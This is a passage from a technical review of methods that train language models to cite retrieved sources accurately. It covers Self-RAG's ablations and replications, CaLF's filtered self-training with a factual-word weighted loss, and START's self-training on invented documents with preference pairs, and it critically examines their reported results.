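On ASQA, Self-RAG 13B gives 31.7% of the expected short answers, nine percentage points fewer than ChatGPT. Each question has several answers, often from different passages, and scoring one sentence at a time doesn't reward covering them all. Asai and colleagues also note that the 7B model tends to write short, closely grounded text. In a separate test on two sets of short factual questions, only 2% of Self-RAG's correct answers were missing from the retrieved passages, compared with 18% for Llama-2-Chat 13B. This suggests that Self-RAG rarely answers from memory, so it will usually miss answers that the search didn't find.

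The base model may matter more than the tokens, which seem to have barely changed correctness on ASQA. The 7B baseline without tokens scored 31.0, about the same as Self-RAG 7B, and Llama-2-Chat 13B did little better.

The ablations, in which Asai and colleagues removed one component at a time, point the same way. They used a 7B model with 50,000 training examples and scored exact match on 150 ASQA questions:

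| Version | Exact match |
|---|---|
| Full system | 32.1 |
| Training without passages or tokens | 31.0 |
| Training with the top search result always inserted, no tokens | 18.1 |
| Answering from the top search result only | 28.6 |
| Support score left out when choosing sentences | 30.6 |

Asai and colleagues take the drop to 18.1 as evidence of the critic's value, but the inserted passages are the more likely cause. The version trained without any passages or tokens lost only 1.1 points, which on 150 questions could easily be chance. The top search result often doesn't match an answer that someone wrote without it, and training on such pairs may teach the model to ignore its sources. If so, the critic helps by finding matching passages, and the tokens themselves contribute little to correctness. None of these ablations includes citation scores, so they don't show what each component adds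 to the citations.

### The human check

People judged 50 sampled outputs from PopQA, a set of short questions about obscure subjects, and from biographies. Excluding outputs that the model itself had marked as irrelevant or unsupported, they rated 92.5% of the PopQA answers and 70% of the biographies as both plausible and supported by the evidence. The support tokens were right 90% of the time on PopQA and 85% on biographies.

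The tokens can be wrong. When asked who wrote *The Lie*, the model found a passage about *Lying*, an essay by Sam Harris, and named Harris as the author. It marked the passage relevant and the answer fully supported.

The figure for biographies is probably too high. In an example about the film director Sergei Bodrov, the model correctly marked its first sentence as supported by the passage. It then used the same passage for two more sentences, which say that Bodrov was born in Moscow and that he heads a producers' guild. The passage contains neither claim, and neither sentence has a support token. The annotators counted the support judgement as correct because the first sentence was supported, but a reader who relies on the tokens would get no warning about the other two. In their study of START, Huang and colleagues later had people rate Self-RAG's citations.

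### Replications and successors

Zhang, Song and colleagues (2024) ran the most informative independent evaluation, in *RAGLAB*. They retrained Self-RAG on Llama-3 models with 8 and 70 billion parameters, using the original data, and compared it with models trained on the same data without the special tokens. Each test used 500 questions. With retrieval always on, the 8B version was less accurate than plain retrieval on six of eight tasks. The 70B version was more accurate on seven and tied on the eighth.

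On ASQA, Self-RAG had the higher exact match at both model sizes (32.3 against 23.8 and 46.0 against 27.6). These gaps support the tokens much more strongly than the original comparison did, though longer answers may explain part of them. On PopQA, the 70B version was more accurate than plain retrieval (45.2 against 39.6) but had a far lower F1 (16.8 against 39.0). F1 here measures word overlap with the expected answer and penalizes extra words. The main results don't include citation scores, so the citation finding still lacks a comparable replication.

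The same experiments suggest that the search token is unreliable. When the 8B model used the token to determine whether to search, its exact match on ASQA fell from 32.3 to 23.6. The original ASQA results avoid this problem because Asai and colleagues set the threshold so that the model always searched.

Later systems have kept Self-RAG's idea more often than its tokens. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) still presents the four tokens as a standard design, next to Corrective RAG, which uses a separate evaluator to judge passages and searches the web if they look poor. But agent software now often gets similar behaviour from prompting. According to *RAGSmith* (2025), such systems tell a model to search when it is unsure and to check its answer against what it found, usually without special fine-tuning. Prompting also works with models that users can't retrain, whereas Zhang and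 colleagues had to leave Self-RAG out of their GPT-3.5 tests because closed models don't accept new tokens.

*SoK* (2026), a survey of agent-based retrieval, warns that prompted self-checking depends on the model's ability to criticize itself, which can suffer from blind spots and overconfidence. Results from closed models are also hard to repeat. *A Reproducibility Study of Metacognitive Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) retested MetaRAG, a related self-checking method, and got generally lower scores than the original, although the relative trends held. Changes to GPT-3.5 between the two studies may account for some of the differences.

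Researchers also still use Self-RAG as a baseline. *Bridging the Long-Tail Gap* (Alam, Surdeanu and Riloff, 2026) tested it on filling in facts about rarely mentioned people and things. Self-RAG 7B got 54.2% exactly right, while the paper's own method got 58.6% using a Llama-2-7B chat model without fine-tuning. But GPT-4o-mini, a stronger model, first summarised the passages for the Llama model, so the result doesn't show that prompting a small model is enough. The task also didn't involve citations. It remains unclear whether newer reasoning models that check their own drafts cite better than a model trained with reflection tokens.

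## CaLF: repeated generation and filtering from four examples

Self-RAG keeps badly supported sentences in its training data and labels them. CaLF (Citation Learning via Factual Consistency Models) discards any answer that fails its filter, trains on the rest, and then has the improved model write new answers. Aly and colleagues, at the University of Cambridge and Amazon Web Services, began with open models that already follow instructions and the four example answers with citations that ALCE supplies. They check answers with a small, freely available model instead of GPT-4.

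Besides the four examples, CaLF uses 1,000 training questions, each with a list of facts that a good answer should contain. For ASQA, these are the short answers that come with the dataset. For ELI5, Gao and colleagues had InstructGPT, an OpenAI model, write three short claims per question. CaLF therefore requires the rough content of the answer to each training question, but not a full answer with citations.

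### One round of CaLF

1. The model writes varied answers to each question from three retrieved passages. In the first round, the untuned model sees some of the four examples in its prompt. Later, the model from the previous round answers without examples.
2. A program makes extra candidates by replacing the citations in a sentence. It tries two replacements per sentence and favours passages that the search system ranked highly, because checking every combination would take too long.
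3. The checker scores each candidate, and the program keeps those that pass three tests.
4. The model trains on the accepted answers plus the four originals, for 100 steps of four examples each.
5. If the pass rate has stopped improving, training ends. Otherwise a new round begins, up to a maximum of eight.

The three tests are citation recall, citation precision and correctness, which is the share of the expected facts that the answer contains. A candidate has to score above the same threshold $\Theta$ on all of them. Recall works as in ALCE. Precision is the average, over sentences and then over the citations $c$ in each sentence, of

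$$\max\big(\phi(c, s_i),\ 1-\phi(C_i \setminus \{c\}, s_i)\big),$$

so a citation counts if it supports the sentence alone or if the other citations fail without it.

One of the paper's examples asks who played Galen in *Planet of the Apes*. Passage 1 names Roddy McDowall, from the television series, and passage 2 names Wright King, from the 1968 film. Suppose that both names are expected facts and that the model produces these four invented candidates:

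| Candidate | Recall | Precision | Correctness | Kept? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| King [2]. McDowall [1]. | 1 | 1 | 1 | Yes |
| King [1]. McDowall [2]. | 0 | 1 | 1 | No |
| King [1][2]. McDowall [1][2]. | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | No |
| King [2]. | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | No |

The swapped citations in the second row get full precision because each is the only citation in its sentence, so removing it leaves nothing to support the sentence. ALCE would give them 0, but the difference doesn't matter here because the recall test rejects the candidate anyway.

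The threshold starts at 0.9 and drops by 0.1 at a time if fewer than three candidates pass. At 0.9, an answer of ten sentences or fewer can't contain an unsupported sentence. On ASQA, the pass rate stays between roughly 6% and 16%, partly by design, since many of the replaced citations are bound to be wrong.

Without the correctness test, a model could get through the filter easily by copying one safe sentence from a passage. Pham and colleagues trained their model without such a test, and its answers became drastically shorter. With CaLF, the ASQA answers of MistralOrca-7B, the best of the three base models, averaged 71 tokens, compared with 65 when prompted. It probably also helped that Aly and colleagues cut the training weight of the token that ends an answer to 0.02. Their models otherwise tended to stop after one sentence.

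### A loss that favours factual words

Ordinary fine-tuning gives every token in an example answer equal weight. The name of an actor then matters no more than the word "was", although only the name determines whether the passage supports the sentence. CaLF multiplies each token's contribution by a weight $w_t$ between 0 and 1:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{FL}} = -\frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y|} w_t \log p_\theta(y_t \mid q, P, y_{<t}).$$

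Here $y$ is the example answer, $q$ the question, $P$ the passages and $\theta$ the model's weights. When every $w_t$ is 1, this is the usual loss.

The weights come from Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its players. Each player's share is the average amount the team gains when that player joins, over every possible joining order. In CaLF, the players are the tokens of a sentence and the winnings are the checker's support score.

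Take the sentence "Galen was played by Wright King [2]" and, to keep the arithmetic short, treat the name "Wright King" and the word "was" as the only players. Suppose the checker gives the sentence 0.90 with both, 0.86 with only the name, 0.30 with only "was", and 0.28 with neither. Then

$$\text{name} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[(0.86-0.28)+(0.90-0.30)\big] = 0.59,$$

$$\text{was} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[(0.30-0.28)+(0.90-0.86)\big] = 0.03.$$

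CaLF rescales the values within each sentence so that the highest becomes 1 and the lowest 0. In this example, the model would learn to write the right name and get no training on "was". Without rescaling, the size of the weights would depend on the sentence's length and the checker's confidence. The citation marker isn't meaningful input for the checker, so CaLF leaves it out of the calculation and gives it a weight of 1.

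Aly and colleagues hoped this would teach the model to cite with little damage to its general command of language. The checker and the language model split text into different tokens, so a program has to match the pieces and average the weights. Aly and colleagues wrote theirs for the particular models they used.

### One checker for filtering and another for scoring

Unlike AGREE, CaLF uses TRUE only for the final citation scores and filters with AlignScore, a 355-million-parameter model. The two checkers have different architectures, and AlignScore was trained on 15 datasets covering several tasks, such as summarization and paraphrasing, while TRUE was trained on six inference datasets. Aly and colleagues decided against a more accurate checker partly because it was too similar to TRUE. When they tried filtering with TRUE, the citation score was suspiciously high.

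As with Self-RAG, the results are more credible than AGREE's because a separate checker produced the final scores. But the two checkers aren't fully independent. AlignScore was also trained partly on inference data, so they may make some of the same mistakes.

AlignScore has weaknesses of its own. It splits a source into chunks of about 350 tokens, scores the sentence against each chunk and keeps the best score. Three ALCE passages come to about 520 tokens, so a sentence that combines information from the first and last may fail. *Less is More for Improving Automatic Evaluation of Factual Consistency* (Wang, Kulkarni and Qi, 2024) also reports that AlignScore handles small changes to names and numbers badly. It gave 0.965 to a sentence that changed "Marie Louise" to "Mari Louze", and its score for a correct elevation fell from 0.98 to 0.02 when the comma was removed from "2,000". Because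 CaLF samples many answers, rejecting some good ones does less harm than accepting bad ones, which the model then trains on.

### Gains over prompting

The table compares prompting with CaLF for three 7-billion-parameter models, averaged over three runs. Aly and colleagues introduced grounded correctness, which counts only the expected facts that an answer contains and the passages support, so a model gets no credit for facts it only remembers.

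| Base model | ASQA citation F1 | ELI5 citation F1 | ASQA grounded correctness | ELI5 grounded correctness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-chat | 49.9 → 70.4 | 38.2 → 66.5 | 25.7 → 29.3 | 10.8 → 11.9 |
| Mistral-Instruct-7B | 22.3 → 76.2 | 19.5 → 66.0 | 27.8 → 30.0 | 11.1 → 13.1 |
| MistralOrca-7B | 55.6 → 81.5 | 43.3 → 73.1 | 31.9 → 34.5 | 12.5 → 13.1 |

Citation F1 rises by 34.1 points on average. This figure is inflated by Mistral-Instruct, which cited very badly when prompted; without that model, the average gain is 26.1 points. Grounded correctness rises in every case, but by much less. On ELI5, MistralOrca's ordinary correctness, which also counts facts from memory, falls from 20.8 to 18.4. The trained model gives fewer of the expected claims overall but supports slightly more of them with a source.

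Aly and colleagues write that all three models beat the 2023 versions of ChatGPT and GPT-4. This holds for the average over both datasets, but on ASQA Llama scored 70.4, below ChatGPT's 73.1. When Gao and colleagues used TRUE to pick the best of four ChatGPT answers, recall was 84.8 and precision 81.6, an F1 of about 83, though TRUE's scores exaggerate that improvement.

The reported average lead over Self-RAG, 24.8 points, is also less reliable than it appears. The lead is 8.7 points on ASQA alone, and the rest comes from ELI5, where Aly and colleagues ran Self-RAG themselves using public code with a known bug.

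### Filtering or weighting?

Aly and colleagues trained MistralOrca on the four examples alone, then added the filtered answers, and finally the weighted loss, to separate the effects of the method's two parts.

| Training | ASQA recall | ASQA precision | ELI5 recall | ELI5 precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four examples | 57.5 | 55.2 | 57.3 | 51.0 |
| With filtered answers | 75.8 | 71.9 | 61.5 | 57.2 |
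| With filtered answers and weighted loss | 84.1 | 83.8 | 72.1 | 66.6 |

On ASQA, most of the improvement comes from filtering. On ELI5, filtering adds 4.2 points of recall and the weighted loss adds 10.6. For Llama on ELI5, however, filtering adds 13.9 points of recall and the weighted loss adds 4.1, while lowering precision from 66.4 to 63.2.

The weighted loss has a more consistent effect on content. Filtering alone lowered Mistral-Instruct's grounded correctness on ASQA from 28.3 to 24.1, and adding the weighted loss raised it to 29.6. Llama's score went from 23.4 to 23.1 with filtering alone, then to 30.7 with the weighted loss added. It seems that filtering teaches a model to cite what it writes and the weighted loss helps it include more of the expected facts.

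These figures come from one run per version, and MistralOrca's gain in that run was larger than its average. Its F1 on ASQA works out to 56.3 at the start and 84.0 at the end, compared with averages of 62.6 and 81.5 over three runs. The combined gain is therefore about 28 points in this run but 19 on average.

### How many rounds, and how many questions?

Most of the improvement on ASQA came in the first three rounds, after which citation F1 leveled off. The stopping rule would have ended training at the fourth round, but Aly and colleagues continued to the eighth, and the scores stayed stable. The pass rate, which depends on AlignScore, rose and flattened along with the citation scores, which come from TRUE. This is some evidence that the model was learning more than AlignScore's quirks.

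CaLF took 13 hours and 51 minutes to train on a single A100 GPU, compared with 1 hour and 2 minutes for training on the four examples alone. Generating the candidate answers takes most of the time, while AlignScore is small enough to filter them and compute the weights with little compute. The trained model takes no more compute to run than any other fine-tuned model of its size. It doesn't need the worked examples that few-shot prompting puts in the prompt or the search among candidate sentences that Self-RAG uses.

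Ecosyste.ms' *learning-to-generate-answers-with-citations*, a copy of the project's code page, lists results for training on a sample of 240 questions, about a quarter of the full set. Training stopped after seven rounds with a citation F1 of 81.4, compared with 80.5 for the full set, but grounded correctness was only 28.9, compared with 34.5. If these results hold up over more runs, a few hundred questions are enough for a model to learn how to cite, but it needs more to learn what to include in its answers.

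### Transfer to other questions

Aly and colleagues tested whether citing skill carries over to questions unlike those in training by training each model on one dataset and testing it on another, without examples in the prompt. MistralOrca trained on ELI5 reached a citation F1 of 79.5 on ASQA, 4.5 points below the same setup trained on ASQA. Trained on ASQA and tested on ELI5, it reached 57.3, about 12 points below the same setup trained on ELI5.

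Llama did much worse when transferring from ASQA to ELI5. After training on ASQA, its citation F1 on ELI5 was 36.5, slightly below the 38.2 from prompting with ELI5 examples and far below the 66.5 from training on ELI5. Aly and colleagues attribute the difficulty to ELI5's broader questions and its web passages, which have little in common with Wikipedia.

They also trained MistralOrca on HAGRID, a collection of questions about people, places and other entities. HAGRID has no lists of expected facts, so CaLF had to drop the correctness test. The model still scored 80.0 for citations on ASQA and gave 38.6% of the expected short answers, compared with 40.0% after training on ELI5. The lists may therefore matter less than the design suggests, but settling this would require a test on the same questions with and without them.

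### Better citations and true statements

A cited passage can support a claim and still be false or about the wrong person. FactScore tests factual accuracy by having models write short biographies and measuring the share of individual claims that are true. MistralOrca with CaLF scored 83.4, compared with 81.2 for Self-RAG 7B and 71.8 for ChatGPT without retrieved passages.

Its citation recall on the same biographies was higher, at 92.7, even though requiring full support for a whole sentence is the stricter test. Aly and colleagues suspect that the search step is responsible, because if it returns passages about someone else, the model can cite them faithfully and still get the biography wrong. When they had the model decline to answer whenever no passage title matched the person's name, its accuracy score rose to 88.9. The model trained on four examples gained more from this rule, going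 from 78.7 to 86.1, so a simple check on the search results improved accuracy more than CaLF's training did.

### What human readers thought

Four people rated answers from CaLF and from the model trained on four examples, both based on MistralOrca. They rated 30 answers per model from each of three sources, 180 in all, and scored informativeness on a scale from 1 to 5.

| Questions | Citation F1, four examples | Citation F1, CaLF | Informativeness, four examples | Informativeness, CaLF |
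|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASQA | 65.2 | 93.7 | 4.07 | 4.67 |
| ELI5 | 68.7 | 82.7 | 4.13 | 3.30 |
| Biographies | 84.3 | 97.3 | 4.60 | 4.87 |

The raters confirmed that CaLF cites better. Their citation scores are higher than TRUE's, probably in part because they accepted citations that support a sentence only partially. The study is small, some raters had co-written the paper, and each rated a separate set of 45 answers, so their agreement can't be measured.

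On ELI5, CaLF's answers were clearly less informative than those of the model trained on four examples, and fluency fell from 4.5 to 4.17. Aly and colleagues attribute this to the search system. They searched ELI5's noisy web crawl with BM25, a fast keyword-matching method that often returns useless passages. The model trained on four examples then draws on information learned in training, while CaLF sticks to the passages, which contain little it can use. ALCE's automatic correctness measure did not reflect the problem, with CaLF scoring 18.4 on ELI5 and the other model 17.3.

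In one printed example, CaLF was asked why soap operas are instantly recognisable. Its answer gave the frame rates stated in its source passage, 30 frames per second for soap operas and 24 for films. It then added that our minds "fill in the missing bits", making soap operas easy to spot, but in the passage that remark is about ordinary films. CaLF's sentence consists almost entirely of phrases from the source, joined into an explanation that the source doesn't give.

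The filter may contribute to the weakness on ELI5. When the passages contain none of the expected facts, almost no answer can pass both the citation tests and the correctness test, so the training data includes few questions where the search failed.

Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) make a similar criticism in *FineRef*. When they replaced one retrieved passage per question with a fluent but irrelevant one, CaLF's performance dropped substantially, especially the share of expected answers it gave. FineRef trains a model to write an answer, label each citation as correct, mismatched or irrelevant to the question, and then write a corrected answer. AlignScore and a relevance model supplied the training labels, and GPT-4o wrote the initial corrections. With MistralOrca, FineRef reached a citation F1 of 84.9 on ASQA and 76.3 on ELI5, about three points above CaLF on each. Its correctness on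 ELI5 was 21.4, compared with 18.4 for CaLF.

FineRef's first drafts on ASQA scored 77.4, below CaLF's final answers. FineRef outscores CaLF only after correcting its drafts, which requires the model to write every answer twice.

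## START: a model improves its own citations over three rounds

CaLF starts with models that already follow instructions, so some of their first answers pass its filter, but START (Self-Taught AttRibuTion) starts with the base version of Llama-2-13B, which has only learned to continue text. When Huang and colleagues, at Harbin Institute of Technology and partner institutions, sampled answers from this model without further training, only 3.24% passed their filter. So before the first round, they warmed it up on examples in which the model generates both the source documents and the answers.

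### Writing the sources after the answer

The warm-up makes each example in five steps:

1. The model answers a question from memory, in at most five sentences and without citations.
2. It splits the answer into separate claims.
3. A program sorts the claims into groups at random.
4. For each group, the model writes a 100-word document that contains the group's claims. The program adds documents that the model wrote for other questions, as distractors.
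5. The program returns to the answer and labels each claim with the document written for it.

Suppose the model answers a question about the Eiffel Tower with five claims: the start of construction, its end, the World's Fair, the height and the repainting. The program might put the start and the repainting in one group and the other three in another. The model then writes document 1 for the first group and document 2 for the second. A sentence that gives both construction dates draws on both documents, so it gets the label [1][2], a kind of example that AGREE's training data lacks.

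START has the model write each document to contain certain claims, so the program can use those claims to assign citations instead of working out which passage supports a finished sentence, as most methods do. A citation can still be wrong if the model leaves out or changes a claim while writing the document. When Huang and colleagues checked the data with TRUE, the cited documents fully supported 92.3% of the statements, and 94.1% had no irrelevant citations.

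Answers that pass TRUE's check can still be unfaithful to their sources. In *Genie*, Yehudai, Carmeli and colleagues (2024) built a related dataset by having models write questions and answers from given passages, then filtering them with TRUE and a second model that predicts human preferences. Human annotators judged only 76% of a sample of the filtered answers faithful to their passages. Many of the remaining errors were subtle, and some of the details the models had added were true.

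The invented documents differ from real search results in several ways. Their facts come from the memory of a 13-billion-parameter model, so a false claim gets a document that repeats it and a citation that looks perfect. The relevant documents together contain everything in the answer, while a real search often misses some of it. The distractors should be easy to spot because they are about other questions, whereas real search results include passages on the right subject that don't support the sentence.

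START's questions also come from Genie. Huang and colleagues drew 5,000 at random from a set of 8,413. IBM's *Genie* collection lists a matching set of about 8,410 questions under Llama, and Yehudai and colleagues used a Llama model with 70 billion parameters. A larger model therefore probably wrote START's questions, although Huang and colleagues describe their method as working without more advanced models. START doesn't use the larger model's answers.

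### What the warm-up taught

Huang and colleagues trained on only a fifth of the examples, for two passes, so that the model's later answers would stay varied. With 64 examples per update, that comes to about 31 updates. The resulting model cited real search results badly. Its citation F1 was 23.5 on ASQA, compared with 38.9 for prompting. (The prompting scores for ASQA and ELI5 match those that Gao and colleagues published for the chat version of Llama-2-13B, so the prompted model had probably had instruction training that START's base model lacked.)

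The same warmed-up model did much better on the invented documents. In the first round, 42.5% of its sampled answers passed a filter that requires every sentence to be supported, so its average citation recall there must have been at least 42.5%, compared with 23.2% on ASQA. Some of the difference may be because the model had trained on a fifth of these examples.

Huang and colleagues suspect that a model has trouble learning to combine several sources from fine-tuning alone, but a later system makes this doubtful as a general explanation. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A3*, had GPT-4 write questions and cited answers from real Wikipedia passages on linked subjects. They then used TRUE to remove every example with a citation F1 below 0.9, which left 13,225 of 31,823. Fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B on these examples, with random passages mixed in, gave a citation recall of 80.0 and precision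 of 79.8 on ASQA.

A3 used a newer base model, a much stronger model to write its training examples, and about 13 times as many examples as START's warm-up, so the real passages may not explain its better results. START's later rounds also suggest that invented documents are good enough, because those rounds reach far higher scores with the same invented documents.

### How START ranks its answers

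In each round, the model writes several new answers to every question from the invented documents. START gives each answer three scores:

- **Support** is the share of sentences that the cited documents entail according to TRUE, as in citation recall.
- **Coverage** is the share of claims in the original warm-up answer that the new answer also contains.
- **Resistance to distractors** compares how probable the new answer $y$ is with and without the irrelevant documents.

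For a question $q$, all documents $D$ and the relevant ones $D_{\text{rel}}$, the last score is

$$\text{Robust}(y) = \frac{P(y \mid q, D_{\text{rel}})}{P(y \mid q, D)}.$$

A value near 1 means that the distractors make little difference. This measure needs invented documents, or at least documents of known origin, because the program has to know which ones are relevant. The three scores combine into

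$$\text{Reward}(y) = \mathbf{1}\{\text{Support}(y)=1\}\times\frac{\text{Coverage}(y)}{\text{Robust}(y)}.$$

The first factor is 1 if every sentence has full support and 0 otherwise. Take three invented answers to the Eiffel Tower question:

| Answer | Support | Coverage | Robust | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: all five claims, correct citations | 1 | 1 | 1.10 | 0.91 |
| B: leaves out the height, correct citations | 1 | 0.8 | 1.00 | 0.80 |
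| C: all five claims, one of three sentences cites the wrong document | 0.67 | 1 | 1.00 | 0 |

START would choose A. Answer C contains as much as A, but a single wrong citation reduces its reward to zero.

The formula can reward an answer for including irrelevant material. Suppose answer B gained a sentence taken from a distractor, with a correct citation to it. Support would stay at 1 and coverage at 0.8, but the answer would now be more probable with the distractor present, which lowers the robustness ratio. If the ratio fell to 0.80, B's reward would rise to 1.00 and B would beat A. Huang and colleagues describe a ratio close to 1 as ideal, so penalizing distance from 1 in either direction would fit their aim better.

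The ratio can also outweigh coverage. As written, it uses the probability of the whole answer, so small differences in each token's probability multiply. If each token in a 100-token answer is 2% more probable without the distractors, the ratio is about 7. START requires coverage of at least 0.8, so coverage varies only between 0.8 and 1 among the answers that pass. Unless the software averages over tokens, the ratio may decide most of the rankings.

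### Learning from the rejected answers

The model first trains for three passes on the highest-ranked answer to each question. START then pairs that answer with worse answers to the same question, some with good support but low coverage and others with good coverage but poor support. Answer C, for instance, could be the worse answer in a pair with A. Huang and colleagues made no pairs for resistance to distractors because the model was already resistant enough after fine-tuning.

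The training method for the pairs is direct preference optimization (DPO). With $x$ for the question and documents, $y^+$ for the better answer and $y^-$ for the worse one, the loss for a pair is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^+\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+\mid x)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^-\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^-\mid x)}\right).$$

Here $\pi_\theta$ is the model in training, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy from just after fine-tuning, $\sigma$ is a function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and $\beta$ is a constant. The two models start out identical, so both fractions equal 1 and the loss is about 0.69. The loss falls as the better answer gains probability relative to the worse one. After one pass over the pairs, the new model writes the answers for the next round.

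### Three rounds

In each round, the model from the previous stage writes answers, and the pass rate is the share that pass the filter. The other columns show how the model scored at the end of each stage when tested on real search results. On StrategyQA, correctness is the share of yes-or-no questions answered correctly.

| Stage | Pass rate | ASQA F1 | ASQA correctness | ELI5 F1 | ELI5 correctness | StrategyQA F1 | StrategyQA correctness |
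|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warm-up | – | 23.5 | 39.2 | 10.0 | 11.9 | 9.5 | 61.2 |
| Round 1 | 42.5% | 72.0 | 42.2 | 48.9 | 11.3 | 46.4 | 73.4 |
| Round 2 | 90.2% | 78.5 | 42.9 | 65.3 | 10.0 | 53.0 | 72.7 |
| Round 3 | 95.9% | 80.0 | 44.2 | 65.6 | 9.6 | 58.2 | 69.6 |

Most of the improvement comes in the first round. Huang and colleagues trained a model on the warm-up examples alone for up to ten passes, and it never matched a model that had completed one round. By the third round, the filter had little left to reject, and citation F1 rose by only 1.5 points on ASQA and 0.3 on ELI5, though it still rose by 5.2 on StrategyQA.

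Correctness improved on ASQA in every round, while ELI5 answers contained fewer of the expected claims each time. StrategyQA accuracy jumped in the first round and then fell by 3.8 points. That is about 19 of the 490 test questions, and the answers involved random sampling, so chance could explain much of the fall. The ELI5 decline is harder to attribute to chance because it continued through all three rounds.

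The search results probably explain this. Gao and colleagues found that the top five passages contain 56.8% of the expected short answers on ASQA but only 9.6% of the expected claims on ELI5. ChatGPT covered 18.6% of the ELI5 claims from memory and 12.0% when given five passages. As with CaLF, a model that learns to stick to its passages loses facts it used to supply from memory. START ends at 9.6% on ELI5, the same as the share in the passages. The exact match is probably a coincidence, since no model uses every available claim, but START clearly had little more to gain from the passages on ELI5, while it still had room to improve on ASQA.

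START's training also can't prepare a model for this situation, because its invented documents always contain the answer. It's unclear whether answers would lose more content with more rounds. In A3, which doesn't train in rounds, ELI5 correctness fell only slightly, from 7.7 for the untuned model to 7.6 after fine-tuning and 7.4 after preference training, while citation recall rose from 2.5 to 48.8.

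### Leaving out the warm-up or the pairs

Huang and colleagues repeated the three rounds once without the warm-up and once without the preference pairs. They also trained Llama-2-13B on answers that two larger open models, Llama-3-70B-Instruct and Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct, wrote from the same questions and the same invented documents. The table shows the final results.

| Version | ASQA F1 | ELI5 F1 | StrategyQA F1 | ASQA correctness | ELI5 correctness | StrategyQA correctness |
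|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| START | 80.0 | 65.6 | 58.2 | 44.2 | 9.6 | 69.6 |
| Without warm-up | 62.4 | 42.2 | 41.9 | 28.6 | 6.4 | 70.4 |
| Without preference pairs | 57.0 | 25.7 | 32.4 | 40.7 | 11.9 | 67.8 |
| Student of Llama-3-70B | 56.9 | 26.8 | 29.5 | 41.1 | 12.9 | 70.8 |
| Student of Mixtral | 64.2 | 34.6 | 43.1 | 40.3 | 13.8 | 63.9 |

Without the warm-up, the pass rate rose from 3.24% in the first round to 41.2% in the second and 83.8% in the third. The model's citation F1 on ASQA rose from 34.4 to 54.6 and then 62.4, and might have kept rising in a fourth round. Huang and colleagues see the warm-up as protection against early stagnation, but this model improved without it, only slowly.

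The loss of content is the better argument for the warm-up. Without it, the model's correctness on ASQA fell from 35.7 to 28.6 over the same three rounds, while START's rose. The few answers that passed in the first round may have been unusually simple, which would have taught the model to write less. This is a guess, since the paper doesn't report answer lengths.

The preference pairs made a larger difference to citations. Without them, citation F1 after three rounds was 23 points lower on ASQA, 40 on ELI5 and 26 on StrategyQA. But ELI5 correctness was 2.3 points higher without them, so the pairs seem to account for most of START's decline there. Pairs that penalize poor support may teach the model to leave out whatever it can't cite, and the pairs for coverage can't fully counter this because every claim they reward is supported by a document.

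CaLF's best model cited about as well as START on ASQA without any preference pairs, though the weighted loss, instruction training and real passages helped it. Rejected answers evidently help START, but other methods can work without them.

### Students of larger models

START's citation scores are at least 15 points higher than both students' on all three datasets, but on ELI5 both students give more of the expected claims than START does. Huang and colleagues present their result as evidence that a model can improve without a stronger teacher, which holds for citation scores.

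The comparison is tilted in START's favour, though, because the students imitated their teachers' answers, while START had three rounds of selection by TRUE plus preference training. START without preference pairs is a closer match for the students, and it scored about the same as the student of Llama-3-70B and below the student of Mixtral. Three rounds of filtered self-training therefore worked about as well as one round of imitating a much larger model, and START's lead came from the preference pairs. The paper doesn't test a student with the same preference training, which would be the obvious next experiment.

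The paper's headline gain of 25.13% matches the average relative improvement over the best published method on each dataset (8.0% on ASQA, 20.4% on ELI5 and 47.0% on StrategyQA). On ASQA and ELI5, that method is FGR, which starts with cited answers from ChatGPT and then uses reinforcement learning. On StrategyQA it is APO, which starts from human-labelled data. The comparison leaves out the two students, although the student of Mixtral beat APO on StrategyQA (43.1 against 39.6). Including that student would lower the average gain to about 21%.

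### Do people agree with TRUE?

Because TRUE both filters START's training data and computes its final citation scores, some of the improvement could come from learning what TRUE accepts. Huang and colleagues had two annotators judge 150 answers, ten from each of five systems on each of the three datasets. The table gives the share of statements that the cited documents supported. For systems with results on all three full test sets, the last column gives the average citation recall measured with TRUE.

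| System | Fully supported | Partially supported | Not supported | Average recall by TRUE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| START | 76.2% | 18.3% | 5.5% | 66% |
| ChatGPT, prompted | 68.5% | 22.1% | 9.4% | – |
| FGR | 58.4% | 28.7% | 12.9% | 52% |
| Student of Llama-3-70B | 54.6% | 32.4% | 13.0% | 39% |
| Self-RAG | 45.7% | 27.5% | 26.8% | 41% |

If START had mainly learned to exploit TRUE, its lead should shrink when people judge instead. Its lead over the student of Llama-3-70B does shrink, from 27 points to about 22, but its leads over FGR and Self-RAG grow. So these judgements show no clear sign that TRUE overrates START, unlike the reranking experiment by Gao and colleagues, in which TRUE's scores rose by more than the human ratings did.

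The sample is small, with only 30 answers from each system. If answers average about four sentences, START's lead over ChatGPT is about nine statements, a difference that chance could easily produce. Its 30-point lead over Self-RAG is much less likely to be due to chance. The paper doesn't report how often the two annotators agreed.

The annotators rated answers on a scale from 1 to 5. For comprehensiveness, START scored 4.6, ChatGPT 4.4 and Self-RAG 2.1. For correctness, START scored 3.5, ChatGPT 3.6 and Self-RAG 2.4. These ratings make START's low ELI5 score look less serious, since the automatic measure only checks for three claims from one reference answer. But the annotators rated only one version of START, so their scores can't show whether its answers became less useful from round to round.

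Huang and colleagues list START's dependence on an outside checker as a limitation and suggest looking for signals inside the language model. *SelfCite* (2025) does this by removing parts of the source text and measuring how the probability of the model's own statement changes. A good citation is necessary, meaning that the statement becomes less probable without the cited text, and sufficient, meaning that it stays probable when only the cited text remains. START's robustness ratio is a similar measurement, applied to whole documents. SelfCite uses its scores to choose among sampled citations and to train on preference pairs, and both methods improved citations in long documents. The model still needs a first round of training to learn the citation format, and SelfCite makes only a preliminary attempt to do that step without outside help.

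## LongCite: teaching small models to cite exact sentences in long documents

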